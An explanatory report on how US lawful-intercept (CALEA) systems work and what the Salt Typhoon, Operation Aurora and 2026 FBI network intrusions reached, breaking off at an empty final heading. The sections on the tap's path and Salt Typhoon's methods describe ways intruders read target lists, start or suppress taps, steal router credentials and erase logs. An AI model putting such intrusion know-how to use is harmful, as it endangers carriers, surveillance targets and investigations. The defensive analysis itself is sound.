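# Salt Typhoon, US wiretap systems and the security risk of government-mandated access points

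## How court-ordered wiretaps are built into phone networks

Lawful intercept is the equipment and procedures a telephone or internet carrier uses to copy a named person's communications to an agency that holds a court order. The U.S. *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA), passed by Congress in 1994, required American carriers to design their networks so that police and intelligence agencies can carry out wiretaps. The equipment became news in 2024, when Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, broke into several large carriers and possibly into the systems that serve these orders, according to Nextgov's *It’s time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say*.

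Lawful intercept is one example of a mandated access point, meaning any interface, store of data or control that exists in a private system because a government requires it. Some security specialists hold that the government's enemies will sooner or later use such access too. Governments have since proposed or adopted other kinds of access inside frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, and people have raised the same objection. How well the objection applies there depends a good deal on how the wiretap equipment works.

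### Why Congress acted

Wiretapping is much older than CALEA. *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2006) describes the older method as little more than attaching wires to terminal posts. Digital switching, mobile phones and features such as call forwarding ended that, and by the mid-1990s an agency needed the carrier's own experts to set up a tap. In April 1994 the FBI gave Congress details of 183 cases in which investigators had technical problems. The largest group, 54 cases, involved mobile systems with too little capacity for all the taps that agencies wanted to run at once; another 33 involved capturing dialled digits. The FBI wanted the law, and half of the list came from an informal survey, so it is better evidence of the kinds of obstacle than of how often investigators met them.

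Earlier statutes already required carriers to give technical help once a court had ordered a wiretap. Congress then settled an open question by requiring carriers to design their networks with that help in mind.

### What carriers must build, and who may switch it on

Section 103 of CALEA gives carriers four duties. A carrier must be able to isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them "to the exclusion of any other communications". It must be able to hand over call-identifying information, the statute's term for the dialling and signalling data that show where a communication came from and where it went. It must deliver both in a form that the government can receive away from the carrier's premises. It must also do this unobtrusively, protecting both the privacy of people the order does not cover and information about the government's interceptions.

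An order names one person, but carriers must be able to tap any subscriber a future order might name, so every line in the network needs the capability. Section 104 adds a capacity requirement. The Attorney General publishes an estimate of how many taps agencies may need to run at once, and carriers must be able to handle that many, subject to rules on who pays.

Congress also set some limits. Agencies may not demand a particular design. A carrier must decrypt what a customer has encrypted only if the carrier supplied the encryption and has the means to undo it. "Information services", a category that includes stored files, electronic publishing and messaging, are exempt from section 103. A carrier that follows a published industry standard counts as compliant. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates carriers, tells them that they may develop their own system, buy one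 from a vendor, or use a "trusted third party", a company that runs wiretaps on carriers' behalf. There is therefore no single American wiretap system to attack or defend. Crystal Morin, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, told Nextgov that CALEA lacks minimum cyber standards for the firms it covers.

Section 105 governs activation. An interception within a carrier's switching premises may begin only with a court order or other lawful authorisation, and only with "the affirmative intervention of an individual officer or employee of the carrier". An FBI agent with a valid order therefore cannot start the tap from a desk at the Bureau. Somebody at the carrier has to act. Under the FCC's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, each carrier appoints a senior officer to answer for this, and its staff need two authorisations, the legal one and the carrier's own, before they enable anything.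 The carrier files these procedures with the FCC. (In January 2025 the FCC went further and read CALEA as a duty to protect phone data from hackers, a reading that EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, defended when the industry asked for its reconsideration.)

In 1994 the law applied to telephone companies. The FCC extended it to the internet eleven years later, in *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005), relying on a clause it had never used before. The clause lets the FCC treat a company as a carrier if its service replaces "a substantial portion" of local telephone service and treating it as a carrier is in the public interest. Opponents wanted this to mean a service that had widely displaced the telephone. The FCC instead chose a functional test, which a service met if it replaced a significant part of what one subscriber used to do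 over a phone line. In 1994 people used that line both to make calls, which internet telephony replaced, and to dial up the internet, which broadband replaced. Opponents also argued that "switching", as Congress understood it in 1994, did not include internet routers. The FCC answered that this reading would prevent it from extending the law to digital services at all.

The new rule covered broadband providers that run their own facilities, and internet telephone services whose users can exchange calls with the ordinary phone network. A federal appeals court upheld it in June 2006 (Congressional Research Service, *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, 2009). The companies had until 14 May 2007 to comply (the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *New CALEA Obligations Require Affected Entities to File SSI Plans*, 2006). In practice, the rule put wiretap functions into internet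 routers as well as telephone switches.

### Two kinds of data and two kinds of order

A full wiretap collects both the content of a communication, meaning the words spoken or the message sent, and its metadata, meaning who took part, when, where and for how long. A pen register collects only metadata. Strictly, a pen register records the numbers a phone dials, while a "trap and trace" records the numbers that call it, and a court may authorise either or both. If an agency has only this authority, CALEA bars the carrier from including data that would disclose the subscriber's physical location, beyond what can be determined from the phone number itself.

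The orders come from two bodies of law. Criminal investigators rely on Title III of a 1968 crime statute, or on state equivalents. *Wiretap Report 2025*, from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, lists 1,735 wiretaps authorised in 2025, split almost evenly between federal and state judges. An original order lasts at most 30 days, but a judge may extend it. The average tap ran for 47 days, and one federal drug investigation in California ran a tap for 330 days. Narcotics were the most serious offence in about half of the applications.

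That count leaves out taps under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), as the U.S. Courts noted in *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026). A separate court hears applications for those taps in secret. It has eleven federal district judges, whom the Chief Justice designates, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which heads the US intelligence agencies. The government applies there when it seeks foreign intelligence, meaning information about terrorism, sabotage, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, secret activities of foreign intelligence services and, since 2024, the international drug trade. FISA has its own provisions for full electronic surveillance and for pen registers.

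Carriers fulfill both criminal and FISA wiretap orders under the same statute. A criminal gang that broke into the system would want to know which of its phones the police are tapping, while a foreign intelligence service would want the FISA entries to learn which of its officers and contacts the United States has identified and, by omission, which it may have missed.

### The path of one order

Baker, Foster and Sharp (2004) describe each part of such a system in *Cisco Architecture for Lawful Intercept in IP Networks*. All three worked for Cisco, a network equipment manufacturer, and the paper describes one vendor's design and has no legal force, but it is still useful for seeing where things can go wrong. An intruder can read the target list (the record of which numbers or accounts are under surveillance), copy what the taps collect, start a tap of his own, or suppress one that an agency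 has ordered. Which of these he can do depends on where in the system he gets in.

The process begins when the agency presents its order to the carrier. Authorised staff enter the order in an administration system, usually by hand, specifying whom to tap, for how long, and whether to collect content, metadata or both. They often have to translate the name or number on the order into an identifier the network recognises. Someone posing as an agency would have to get a forged order past these employees, so section 105 offers real protection against impostors.

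The FCC's rules also require carriers to keep a signed record of every interception. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the record must include the telephone or circuit number, the start time, the officer who presented the order, the person who signed the order, the responsible employee, and the type of tap, such as pen register, Title III or FISA. The rules don't specify where a carrier must keep this record, but anyone who can read it or the administration system has the target list without listening to any calls. An engineer who spoke anonymously to Nextgov called this kind of wiretap data prime intelligence for any nation-state adversary. Someone who can also write to the administration system could add or remove targets.

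To activate a tap, the administration system passes the order to a mediation device, a server that manages the taps. The mediation device then sends a request to an intercept access point, where the traffic is copied. This is typically the router or switch at the network's edge to which the target's line connects. The request contains a filter that describes which traffic to copy, an address to which the copies should go, and an expiry time. The router checks that the request comes from a user with the right cryptographic keys and privileges, but it cannot check whether a judge approved the tap. An intruder who obtains those keys and privileges can write a filter for any subscriber on that router and have the copies sent to an address of their choosing. Because the intruder has bypassed the administration system, the tap need not appear on its target list. Baker and colleagues recognised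 this danger and called for strict control over access to any router with the intercept capability, and for logging and auditing to catch unauthorised attempts.

The router then copies the matching traffic and forwards the original. Metadata often comes from a different machine, such as the server that sets up internet calls. In that case the metadata has to arrive first, because the mediation device needs it to identify the call's network addresses before it can request the content from a router. Interference with the call server could therefore prevent the agency from getting either the metadata or the content.

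An intruder may be able to suppress a tap without deleting anything. In the Cisco design, a tap expires unless the mediation device keeps renewing it, and it normally does not survive a router restart. This is a sensible safeguard against a fault leaving someone under surveillance after the order has run out, but it also lets an intruder end a lawful tap by blocking the renewals or restarting the router. The mediation device is supposed to notice the loss, through periodic checks or a regular signal in the data stream, and set the tap up again.

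The copies return to the mediation device, which puts them into the format that the agency's country requires and duplicates them if several agencies are watching the same person. Baker and colleagues expected the device to be "a prime target for attacks". It receives the orders, issues the requests, renews the taps and handles everything they collect, so an intruder in full control of it could commit all four kinds of misuse. If a trusted third party runs the intercept function for several carriers, a single break-in might expose targets of more than one. The carriers remain legally responsible, and the FCC does not require these third parties to register.

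In the last step, the carrier sends metadata and content to the agency over separate channels, partly because some orders cover metadata alone. Telephone and mobile carriers must deliver call-identifying messages within eight seconds at least 95 per cent of the time. An intruder on these channels, or at the agency's end, would see who is calling whom almost as it happens. The intruder could not start a tap from there, at least if the carrier has followed the Cisco model, in which the agency can submit orders and receive results but has no access to the systems in between.

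Encryption limits what an intruder can learn from stolen wiretap data. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts recorded 525 wiretaps in 2025 that encountered encryption, and in 486 of them officials could not read the messages. An intruder who copied those messages would get the same encrypted text, but could still read the target list and much of the metadata.

### Why hardly anyone can see a tap

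A wiretap is useless if its target can detect it, so Baker and colleagues planned for a target who can check network addresses, trace the route that their traffic takes, and notice odd signalling or a drop in quality. They therefore put the copying on a device that the traffic would pass through anyway, which avoids rerouting the traffic or changing the customer's own equipment.

Secrecy inside the carrier is nearly as strict. The same design calls for mechanisms that keep unauthorised personnel from "performing or knowing about" lawful taps, and section 103 requires carriers to protect information about the government's interceptions. This is presumably because a phone company has thousands of employees, any of whom might warn a friend about a tap or sell a target's name.

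These precautions also help hide an intruder's taps. By design, the customer being tapped notices nothing unusual, and the technicians who maintain the router may not be allowed to see the list of taps running on it. A small authorised group would have to notice the intrusion or find it in the logs, which an intruder with enough privileges may be able to alter. The Code of Federal Regulations requires carriers to tell the affected agencies when an outsider has compromised a tap, but that duty begins only "upon discovery".

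A carrier that regularly compares the taps running on its routers with the signed authorisations in its files has a fair chance of discovering that an intruder has started or suppressed a tap. This comparison does not reveal an intruder who reads the target list or copies what a lawful tap has collected, because every order stays in force and the agencies still receive their data. The only trace is in an access log, which somebody has to think to check.

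## What Salt Typhoon reached inside US carriers

Outsiders cannot inspect the access logs of the carriers that Salt Typhoon broke into. They know about the campaign from a few short government statements, a long technical advisory that agencies of thirteen countries published in August 2025, the carriers' remarks, and newspaper reports that rely heavily on unnamed officials. The broad facts are fairly well established, but there is less evidence about the wiretap systems than many accounts suggest.

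### From two internet providers to nine carriers

On 27 August 2024 the Washington Post reported that Chinese hackers had compromised at least two major US internet providers. In late September the Wall Street Journal identified the group as Salt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for it, and on 5 October it reported that the intruders might have reached wiretap systems. It listed Verizon, AT&T and Lumen Technologies among the victims. In the government's first public response, in October, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said they were investigating unauthorised access to commercial telecoms infrastructure by "actors affiliated with the People's Republic of China". They had notified the affected companies and offered technical help.

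The number of victims grew as carriers learned what to look for. Fortune (2024) reported that in early December the White House counted eight American firms, with further victims in dozens of countries. On 27 December Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser, added a ninth, after the government had sent carriers a "hunting guide" for this kind of intrusion. Nine is therefore a minimum, and Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, still wrote "at least nine" in November 2026. Press reports and the companies themselves have named seven: Verizon, AT&T, T-Mobile, Lumen, Charter, Consolidated Communications and Windstream. The satellite company Viasat became a known victim in June 2025.

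It is less clear how long the intruders stayed. US officials estimated in late 2024 that the campaign had run for one to two years before anyone noticed it, and Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) gives a two-year period for the American carriers. No agency has published entry dates for each carrier.

It is also disputed when the intrusion ended. AT&T and Verizon announced in December 2024 that they had contained it. Senator Maria Cantwell wrote in a February 2026 letter that the hackers were likely still inside US networks and might also have breached congressional staff's email accounts. The letter appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks*. Neither side has published forensic evidence that would settle the dispute.

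### The ways in

The best technical source is *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide to Feed Global Espionage* (2025), an advisory the National Security Agency issued that August with CISA, the FBI and foreign partners. It draws on investigations in several countries and describes a cluster of activity, going back to at least 2021, that "partially overlaps" with what security companies call Salt Typhoon. The techniques in it are therefore good evidence of how these hackers work, but they do not prove what happened at Verizon or AT&T.

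The agencies wrote that the hackers were having "considerable success" with publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. The agencies had seen no use of zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the manufacturer has a fix. The exploited equipment included remote-access gateways from Ivanti, firewalls from Palo Alto Networks and routers from Cisco. Cisco had fixed one of the router flaws in 2018. Another, from 2023, let attackers bypass the login with a specially written request to the router's web management page and create an administrator account. A second flaw then gave that account full control of the device. The hackers could log in to some routers without exploiting a flaw, because the owners had left "cisco" as both the username and the password.

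The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2025 that the intruders had taken over a high-level network management account that lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The account gave them access to more than 100,000 routers in what the paper's sources identified as AT&T's network. The company has not published its own version of events, but the report is consistent with the basic security failures the agencies described.

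There is little public evidence that Salt Typhoon exploited a zero-day in Versa Director, a product that internet providers use to manage their customers' networks, though some accounts say it did. Black Lotus Labs, Lumen's research team, published its analysis of the flaw on 27 August 2024 and attributed the attacks, with moderate confidence, to Volt Typhoon, a different Chinese group that US officials associate with preparations for sabotage. The Washington Post published its first report on the hacked internet providers the same day, which may be why some accounts confuse the two stories. The agencies' list of exploited products doesn't include Versa, but the list is not exhaustive, so Salt Typhoon may have used the flaw as well.

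The hackers also made some use of Signalling System 7 (SS7), the old and poorly protected protocol through which phone networks exchange information about calls and texts. A former US official told Gallagher that they used it for early reconnaissance. That official and a second official said the hackers did not get into the American networks through it.

### From one router to the next

A single router gives hackers only limited access to a carrier's network. The agencies describe how these hackers got further by stealing network administrators' passwords.

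Administrators of a large network usually log in to its routers through a central authentication server. Many routers also have a diagnostic feature, called packet capture, that records passing traffic. The hackers turned it on and set it to record only login traffic. The router and the server encrypt these logins with a shared key, but in at least one case the router stored the key in an encoding that anyone can reverse. With the recording and the key, an intruder can decrypt administrators' passwords and use them to log in to other routers. Sometimes the hackers instead changed a router's settings so that it sent login attempts to their own server.

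To keep their access, the hackers edited the lists of addresses from which a router accepts connections. They opened encrypted tunnels to carry data out and ran their tools inside a small Linux environment on the router that operators rarely monitor. They also deleted logs or switched logging off. In addition, they used traffic mirroring, an ordinary router function that sends a copy of passing traffic to another port or address. Anyone who controls this function can copy a subscriber's unencrypted communications without using the lawful intercept equipment, so a stolen call does not by itself show that someone misused a wiretap.

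Carriers connect their networks directly to one another, and the hackers used these trusted links to pass from one company to the next. The best documented case is T-Mobile's. According to Insurance Journal (2024), its engineers saw unauthorised users running commands on routers, apparently to map the network, and recognised some from earlier Salt Typhoon activity. SecurityWeek reported that the attack came through the network of a wireline provider connected to T-Mobile's, and T-Mobile cut the connection.

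In August 2026 T-Mobile explained that it had meant this literally. After months of searching for suspicious activity, its head of security, Jeff Simon, and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). OODA Loop's *T-Mobile Cyber Staff Chopped Cable After Finding Chinese Hack* reports that a piece of the yellow cable now hangs in a frame at T-Mobile's headquarters. This is the company's own account of its success, but it largely matches what T-Mobile said in 2024, except that the company declined at the time to identify the attacker definitively.

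### Call records, calls and texts

Most later accounts of the damage are based on a single paragraph that the FBI and CISA published on 13 November 2024. The agencies said the hackers had obtained customer call records, the private communications of a limited number of people, and certain information that was subject to court-ordered requests from US law enforcement. They said they expected to learn more. In April 2025, the FBI listed the same three items in almost the same words in the notice that Nextgov/FCW covered.

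Call records were by far the largest part of what the hackers took. The stolen metadata included dates and times, phone numbers, internet addresses and identifiers unique to each phone. Press reports put the number of affected users at more than a million, most of them in the Washington, D.C. area, while a newspaper account reproduced by OODA Loop refers to millions of Americans. The FBI and CISA gave no figure in their statement, so "more than a million" is best taken as an order of magnitude. Neuberger said that a "large number" of the people whose data the hackers directly accessed were "government targets of interest".

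Records on that scale are valuable even without the content of the calls. A foreign intelligence service can use them to identify the phones of people around a minister or a general, and to decide whose calls are worth collecting. This would fit the view of White House officials, reported by Fortune, that the hackers concentrated on one region and on very senior officials.

The hackers obtained the content of far fewer calls and texts. The FBI and CISA wrote only of "a limited number of individuals", mostly people in government or politics. Federal authorities confirmed in October 2024 that the hackers had targeted the phones of Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, and his running mate JD Vance. The hackers also targeted staff of Kamala Harris's campaign. They did not necessarily intercept calls on every phone they targeted. Press reports say they obtained audio of some prominent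 people's calls, but the FBI and CISA named nobody in their statement.

### How good is the evidence on the wiretap systems?

The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 5 October 2024 in cautious terms, citing people familiar with the matter. In the passage quoted in Slashdot's *U.S. Wiretap Systems Targeted in China-Linked Hack*, the intruders were "potentially accessing" information from the systems used for court-authorised wiretapping and "might have held access" to that infrastructure "for months or longer". On its own, this is a credible lead that the intruders may have had access. Reuters soon dropped this caution in a retelling carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2024), which said the hackers had "obtained information" from the wiretap systems.

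The November statement from the FBI and CISA is stronger because both agencies put their names to it and it says without qualification that the hackers copied "certain information that was subject to U.S. law enforcement requests". That phrase is vague and could mean the numbers on the target list, communications that a tap had already collected, or old billing records that a carrier had looked up for detectives under a court order. The agencies did not say which machine or which carriers the information came from.

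In a briefing the following month, an FBI official described the forensic analysis of two hacked carriers. Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) quotes the official as saying that the hackers explored other parts of the network "before pivoting to the CALEA system and surrounding devices". This is the most specific public evidence that Salt Typhoon reached lawful intercept equipment. Nextgov/FCW does not name the carriers, and the official's remark does not establish what the hackers did once they reached that equipment.

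In the autumn of 2024, unnamed officials also told reporters that the hackers had an almost complete list of the phone numbers under wiretap. The claim is plausible because judges authorise so few criminal wiretaps in a year that a target list is a small file, which an intruder could copy in seconds. But each carrier (or its contractor) keeps its own list, so a nearly complete national list would require access at several companies. AT&T and Verizon together might have supplied much of it, or the officials might have meant the list at one carrier. The FBI and CISA did not repeat the claim in their statements of November 2024 and April 2025. The report is serious, but it deserves less confidence than the claim that the hackers reached the equipment.

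The carriers have added little. AT&T said in December 2024 that it was "monitoring and remediating" its networks to protect customers' data (quoted in Fortune, 2024). T-Mobile said it had no evidence of an attack on its wiretap system, according to PhoneArena's *T-Mobile engineers caught Chinese hackers attacking its routers*, but the same article lists T-Mobile among the companies whose wiretap systems the hackers had broken into. Journalists have often conflated breaches of carriers with breaches of their wiretap systems.

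By August 2026 reporters no longer hedged the claim that the intrusion reached the systems used for wiretap requests. Defense One's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (2026) states it as fact. That is a fair reading of the FBI official's remark, but the public evidence for it still dates from the last three months of 2024.

### What the government has not disclosed

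Nobody in government has said publicly whether the hackers saw FISA orders. They quite possibly did, since the FBI official who briefed reporters in December 2024 said CALEA systems include orders under Title I of FISA, which covers electronic surveillance of foreign powers and their agents. The official declined to say which FISA systems the hackers had accessed.

Fortune (2024) reported that the FBI's description of the stolen material suggested the hackers might have been trying to reach FISA programmes, but officials had by then come to think they wanted deep, general access to Americans' communications. If so, they may have found the wiretap systems while exploring the network. Even then, an intelligence service would have been very unlikely to ignore a list of its own exposed agents.

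It is also unknown whether the hackers started or altered any tap. An intruder can misuse a lawful intercept system in four ways: reading the target lists, copying intercepted material, starting an illegitimate tap or suppressing a lawful one. Press reports describe the first, and the FBI and CISA statement is compatible with the second. Officials have spoken only of theft and copying, and no public statement describes or rules out the last two.

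The silence could mean that investigators looked and found nothing, that they found something and classified it, or that the logs no longer showed what had happened. The last is a real possibility because these hackers delete logs and often use methods that make a router record their activity as coming from a local address. Finding no trace of a false tap is therefore weaker evidence that none existed than it would be if the logs were intact.

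### Attribution and China's denial

Other security companies use names such as GhostEmperor, RedMike and OPERATOR PANDA for Salt Typhoon, though the agencies that issued the 2025 advisory warn that these groupings may not match their own exactly. Western specialists generally believe that China's Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service, runs the group.

The US Treasury made the first formal accusation against named parties on 17 January 2025, when it sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a man based in Shanghai, and Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, a company it alleged had "direct involvement" in Salt Typhoon. In April the FBI publicised a reward of up to $10 million for information on individuals behind the campaign. The August advisory named two more companies, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie, and described all three companies as suppliers of cyber products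 and services to units of the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army.

The agencies published technical indicators that defenders can use to recognise an intrusion. They did not publish the evidence that ties the intrusions to the three companies, presumably because it would reveal how they got it. Readers outside government therefore have to rely on the agreement of agencies in thirteen countries. These agencies share intelligence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than thirteen separate investigations would be, but several of their governments signed despite having commercial reasons to avoid a quarrel with China.

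China denies the accusations. Lin Jian, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said in November 2024 that China had "no interest in interfering in other countries' internal affairs through cyberspace", according to Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Caught Hackers Early, Averting Data Leak* (2024). The following month Liu Pengyu of the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of using cyber security "to smear and slander China", and told it to stop its own cyberattacks on other countries. Both denials are general and do not address the technical findings.

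### The wider campaign and the footholds of Chinese carriers

American phone companies were only some of Salt Typhoon's victims. The 2025 advisory also covers government, transport, hotel and military networks. The agencies say that combining data from phone companies, hotels and transport firms lets Chinese intelligence follow a person's communications and movements around the world. A June 2025 Homeland Security report described how Salt Typhoon had compromised the Army National Guard's network in one US state. In December 2025 defenders detected intrusions at several House of Representatives committees, and officials later attributed them to the same group.

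In August 2025 the FBI cited about 200 victims and 80 countries. Some reports give this as 200 companies across 80 countries, while Cantwell's letter says "more than 200 U.S. organizations and 80 countries", which would make the American share far larger. Her letter also says that the hackers "targeted" these organisations, which doesn't necessarily mean that they lost anything. Neither total measures the same thing as the count of nine US carriers.

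In *Stranger Pings* (2026), published in August, the House Select Committee on China raised a different worry, about the state-owned carriers China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom. The FCC had denied or revoked certain US licences for these carriers between 2019 and 2022. The committee found that all three still had equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States, because the FCC's decisions had covered the services they sold and not the hardware they kept. China Mobile alone had at least 143 active network assets in American facilities.

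The committee tried to connect these footholds with Salt Typhoon. It examined how traffic reached 58 groups of internet addresses that CISA had tied to the hackers' servers. Between 22 and 25 September 2024, as the campaign was becoming public, China Mobile International's network appeared in the routes at least 192 times. The committee argued that this helped keep the servers reachable while American defenders were trying to cut them off.

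The finding is weaker than it sounds because the committee checked the routes every eight hours, so one lasting route could be counted many times. A large international carrier also appears in many routes because it carries other people's traffic, and the figure of 192 means little without a comparison with carriers of similar size. The committee conceded that the data did not definitively link China Mobile to the campaign, and it did not allege that the company's American staff knew of the campaign. The routing evidence does not show how anyone reached a wiretap system. It does show that Chinese state companies kept a physical presence in the American internet that could be useful in a later operation.

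The Chinese embassy objected to "overstretching the concept of national security". In *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence*, published in the state-run *Global Times*, Chen (2026) quoted Chinese experts who said the claims had no factual basis and showed a misunderstanding of how global communications work.

### Why there is no official post-mortem

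The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts within the Department of Homeland Security, examined major incidents and published its findings. It was investigating Salt Typhoon and preparing a report on how to prevent a repeat. On 20 January 2025, the first day of the second Trump administration, acting homeland security secretary Benjamine Huffman signed a memo ending all of the department's advisory boards, including this one, before the board had finished its work.

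Other inquiries have covered only part of the subject. The House committee studied Chinese carriers, and its public report does not reconstruct the break-ins at American ones. The 2025 advisory explains the hackers' methods without linking them to particular companies. Issued more than half a year after the board's end, it still called the hackers' means of entry "a critical information gap" and asked organisations for details of compromises.

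Private companies probably hold some of the missing detail. In June 2025 Cantwell wrote to the chief executives of AT&T and Verizon to ask which vulnerabilities the hackers had used to get in and what proof the companies had that the hackers were gone. Both companies had hired the security firm Mandiant to assess their networks. According to Cantwell, Mandiant did not hand over its reports when she asked for them. In February 2026 she urged Ted Cruz, the chairman of the Commerce Committee, to call both chief executives to a hearing.

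## Intrusions into surveillance records at Google and the FBI

Intruders can learn whom the United States is watching without reaching a phone company's wiretap equipment. Any company that receives a surveillance order needs some record of whose account it covers, and the agency that obtained the order keeps the results. In 2009 intruders reportedly reached such a record at Google. In 2026 others got into an FBI network that holds the results of phone surveillance.

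### Google's database of surveillance orders

In January 2010 Google announced that it had detected an attack from China the previous month. David Drummond, its chief legal officer, wrote that the attackers had stolen intellectual property and that one of their main goals was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. They had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. The security firm McAfee named the campaign Operation Aurora.

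A different account of the attackers' purpose emerged in the spring of 2013. *'Aurora' Cyber Attackers Were Really Running Counter-Intelligence* (Corbin, 2013) reported that Dave Aucsmith, a senior director at Microsoft, told a conference in April that the attackers had been looking, at his company, for "the accounts that we had lawful wiretap orders on". A month later the Washington Post, citing current and former government officials, reported that the hackers at Google had gained access to a database with years of information about US surveillance targets, in an article that The Japan Times (2013) also carried. The database covered thousands of court orders for monitoring suspects' email, along with classified orders under FISA, according to TechCentral.ie's *Aurora hackers may have accessed law enforcement targets* (2013).

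The claim is credible, but not much supports it. The Post cited more than one official, and they described a dispute in which the FBI and the Justice Department asked for Google's technical logs to assess the damage and Google resisted. Such a dispute would be unlikely if the database were unimportant. But the officials were anonymous, they spoke three years after the event, and it was unclear how much the hackers had learned. Google declined to comment. Aucsmith's remarks don't corroborate the claim, because he soon withdrew them, explaining that he had been referring to media statements from January 2010 and not to any Microsoft finding. Another Microsoft manager said the Aurora attacks had never breached the company's network.

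The claim that the hackers broke in to reach the database has even less support. Jeffrey Carr, the head of the security firm Taia Global, thought it "likely a crime of opportunity" because the same group was attacking more than twenty companies at once. The objection is reasonable, though a group can want different things from different victims, and it does not affect the claim that the hackers got in. A former official also cautioned that the operation might have been meant to deceive American intelligence.

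Schwartz (2013), in *Google Aurora Hack Was Chinese Counterespionage Operation*, also reports an older claim by Bruce Schneier, then chief security technology officer at the telecoms company BT. Schneier said that Google had built a "backdoor access system" into Gmail to comply with search warrants, and that the hackers had used it to get into the activists' accounts. He was describing a tool for opening accounts, whereas the officials described a record of orders. Schwartz reports no confirmation of Schneier's version from Google or the government, and the officials' version does not depend on it.

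CALEA probably had little to do with the database, since the law exempts information services, including messaging. Google still had to obey court orders, and a company that has received thousands of them will have a similar database whether or not a law governs how it designs its systems.

### The breach of the FBI's surveillance network

Aucsmith had also told his audience that a foreign service wanting to know whether its agents had been discovered could break into either the FBI, which was "presumably" difficult, or the companies that receive the court orders. In 2026 someone did break into the FBI, using an outside company's systems.

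On 17 February the FBI began investigating abnormal log information on one of its networks. It first told Congress on 4 March, and CNN first reported the incident the next day. Publicly, the bureau confirmed only that it had "identified and addressed suspicious activities on FBI networks". According to the notice to Congress, which the Associated Press obtained and quoted in an article carried by Newsday, the affected system was unclassified and held "returns from legal process, such as pen register and trap and trace surveillance returns". A return is what a carrier sends back in response to an order. The system also held personally identifiable information about people under FBI investigation. The Wall Street Journal reported, in an article republished by To Vima, that the records covered incoming and outgoing calls, internet and website addresses and some routing information, but not the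 content of communications.

Accounts differ on how much of the FBI's surveillance the network handled. *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network* (Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2026) cites one source who connected the incident to a system for managing wiretaps and foreign intelligence warrants. Nextgov/FCW could not independently confirm a link to wiretap systems (*FBI is probing ‘suspicious’ breach into bureau networks*). Security Boulevard's *FBI is Investigating the ‘Sophisticated’ Hack of Its Surveillance System* (2026) identifies the network as the Digital Collection System Network. The notice supports a narrower description, though its "such as" leaves room for other kinds of record. The network was unclassified, so the intruders would not have found classified FISA orders there if the FBI followed its own rules.

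The notice described the intruders' techniques as sophisticated and said they included "leveraging a commercial Internet Service Provider vendor's infrastructure" to exploit the FBI's network security controls. The vendor might be an internet provider that serves the FBI, or a firm that supplies an internet provider. Fox News (2026), relaying Politico, puts the apostrophe after "Provider", which favours the second reading. Either way, the intruders began outside the FBI and then had to get past its own defences.

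On 23 March senior Justice Department officials decided that the breach was a "major incident" under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which sets security duties for agencies and their contractors. Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) explains that the term covers any breach likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security or other US interests. It also covers a breach that exposes a significant amount of personal information. Published accounts do not make clear which test the officials applied, so we can't tell from the label what the intruders took. An agency has seven days to notify Congress once it has reasonable grounds for such a finding.

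In early April an FBI spokesperson confirmed the anomalous activity on an unclassified network, the entry "through a third party" and the major-incident finding, but did not say what data the intruders had seen. *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said the bureau had established that targets' phone numbers were exposed. They also described the Justice Department's new notice to Congress. Bloomberg, which reviewed that notice, reported that it did not specify which data the intruders might have compromised. The two people may have known more than the notice contained. Given what the system stored, the numbers were likely exposed, but no named official has confirmed it.

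### The suspected link to China

The attribution to China rests entirely on unnamed sources. In March, people familiar with the investigation told the Wall Street Journal that investigators believed hackers affiliated with the Chinese government were responsible, but that the inquiry was at an early stage and its conclusions could change. In April, Sakellariadis called the intrusion "China-linked" in the Politico article *FBI declares suspected Chinese hack of U.S. surveillance system*, and Fox News reported being told that China was responsible. Neither notice to Congress identified the hackers, and Nextgov/FCW had not independently confirmed a definitive link to China.

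China is a reasonable suspect in the FBI breach, but the public evidence does not show that it was responsible. The Journal's sources did not know whether Salt Typhoon or another group had done it. CPO Magazine's *FBI Surveillance System Security Breach Declared a Major Cyber Incident* takes the closing remark in the FBI's April statement, about "countering nation-state and cybercriminal activity", as a hint that a state was responsible. That is weak evidence, because the remark is a stock phrase that also mentions criminals. The article also says the tactics mirror Salt Typhoon's, but many groups break in through suppliers.

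Fox News was also told that the hack involved FBI systems in the Virgin Islands, not at headquarters. If so, the intruders may have reached only one office's records, or they may have used a remote office to get into larger systems. No other outlet that covered the breach in detail seems to have reported this.

### The intrusions reported in December 2026

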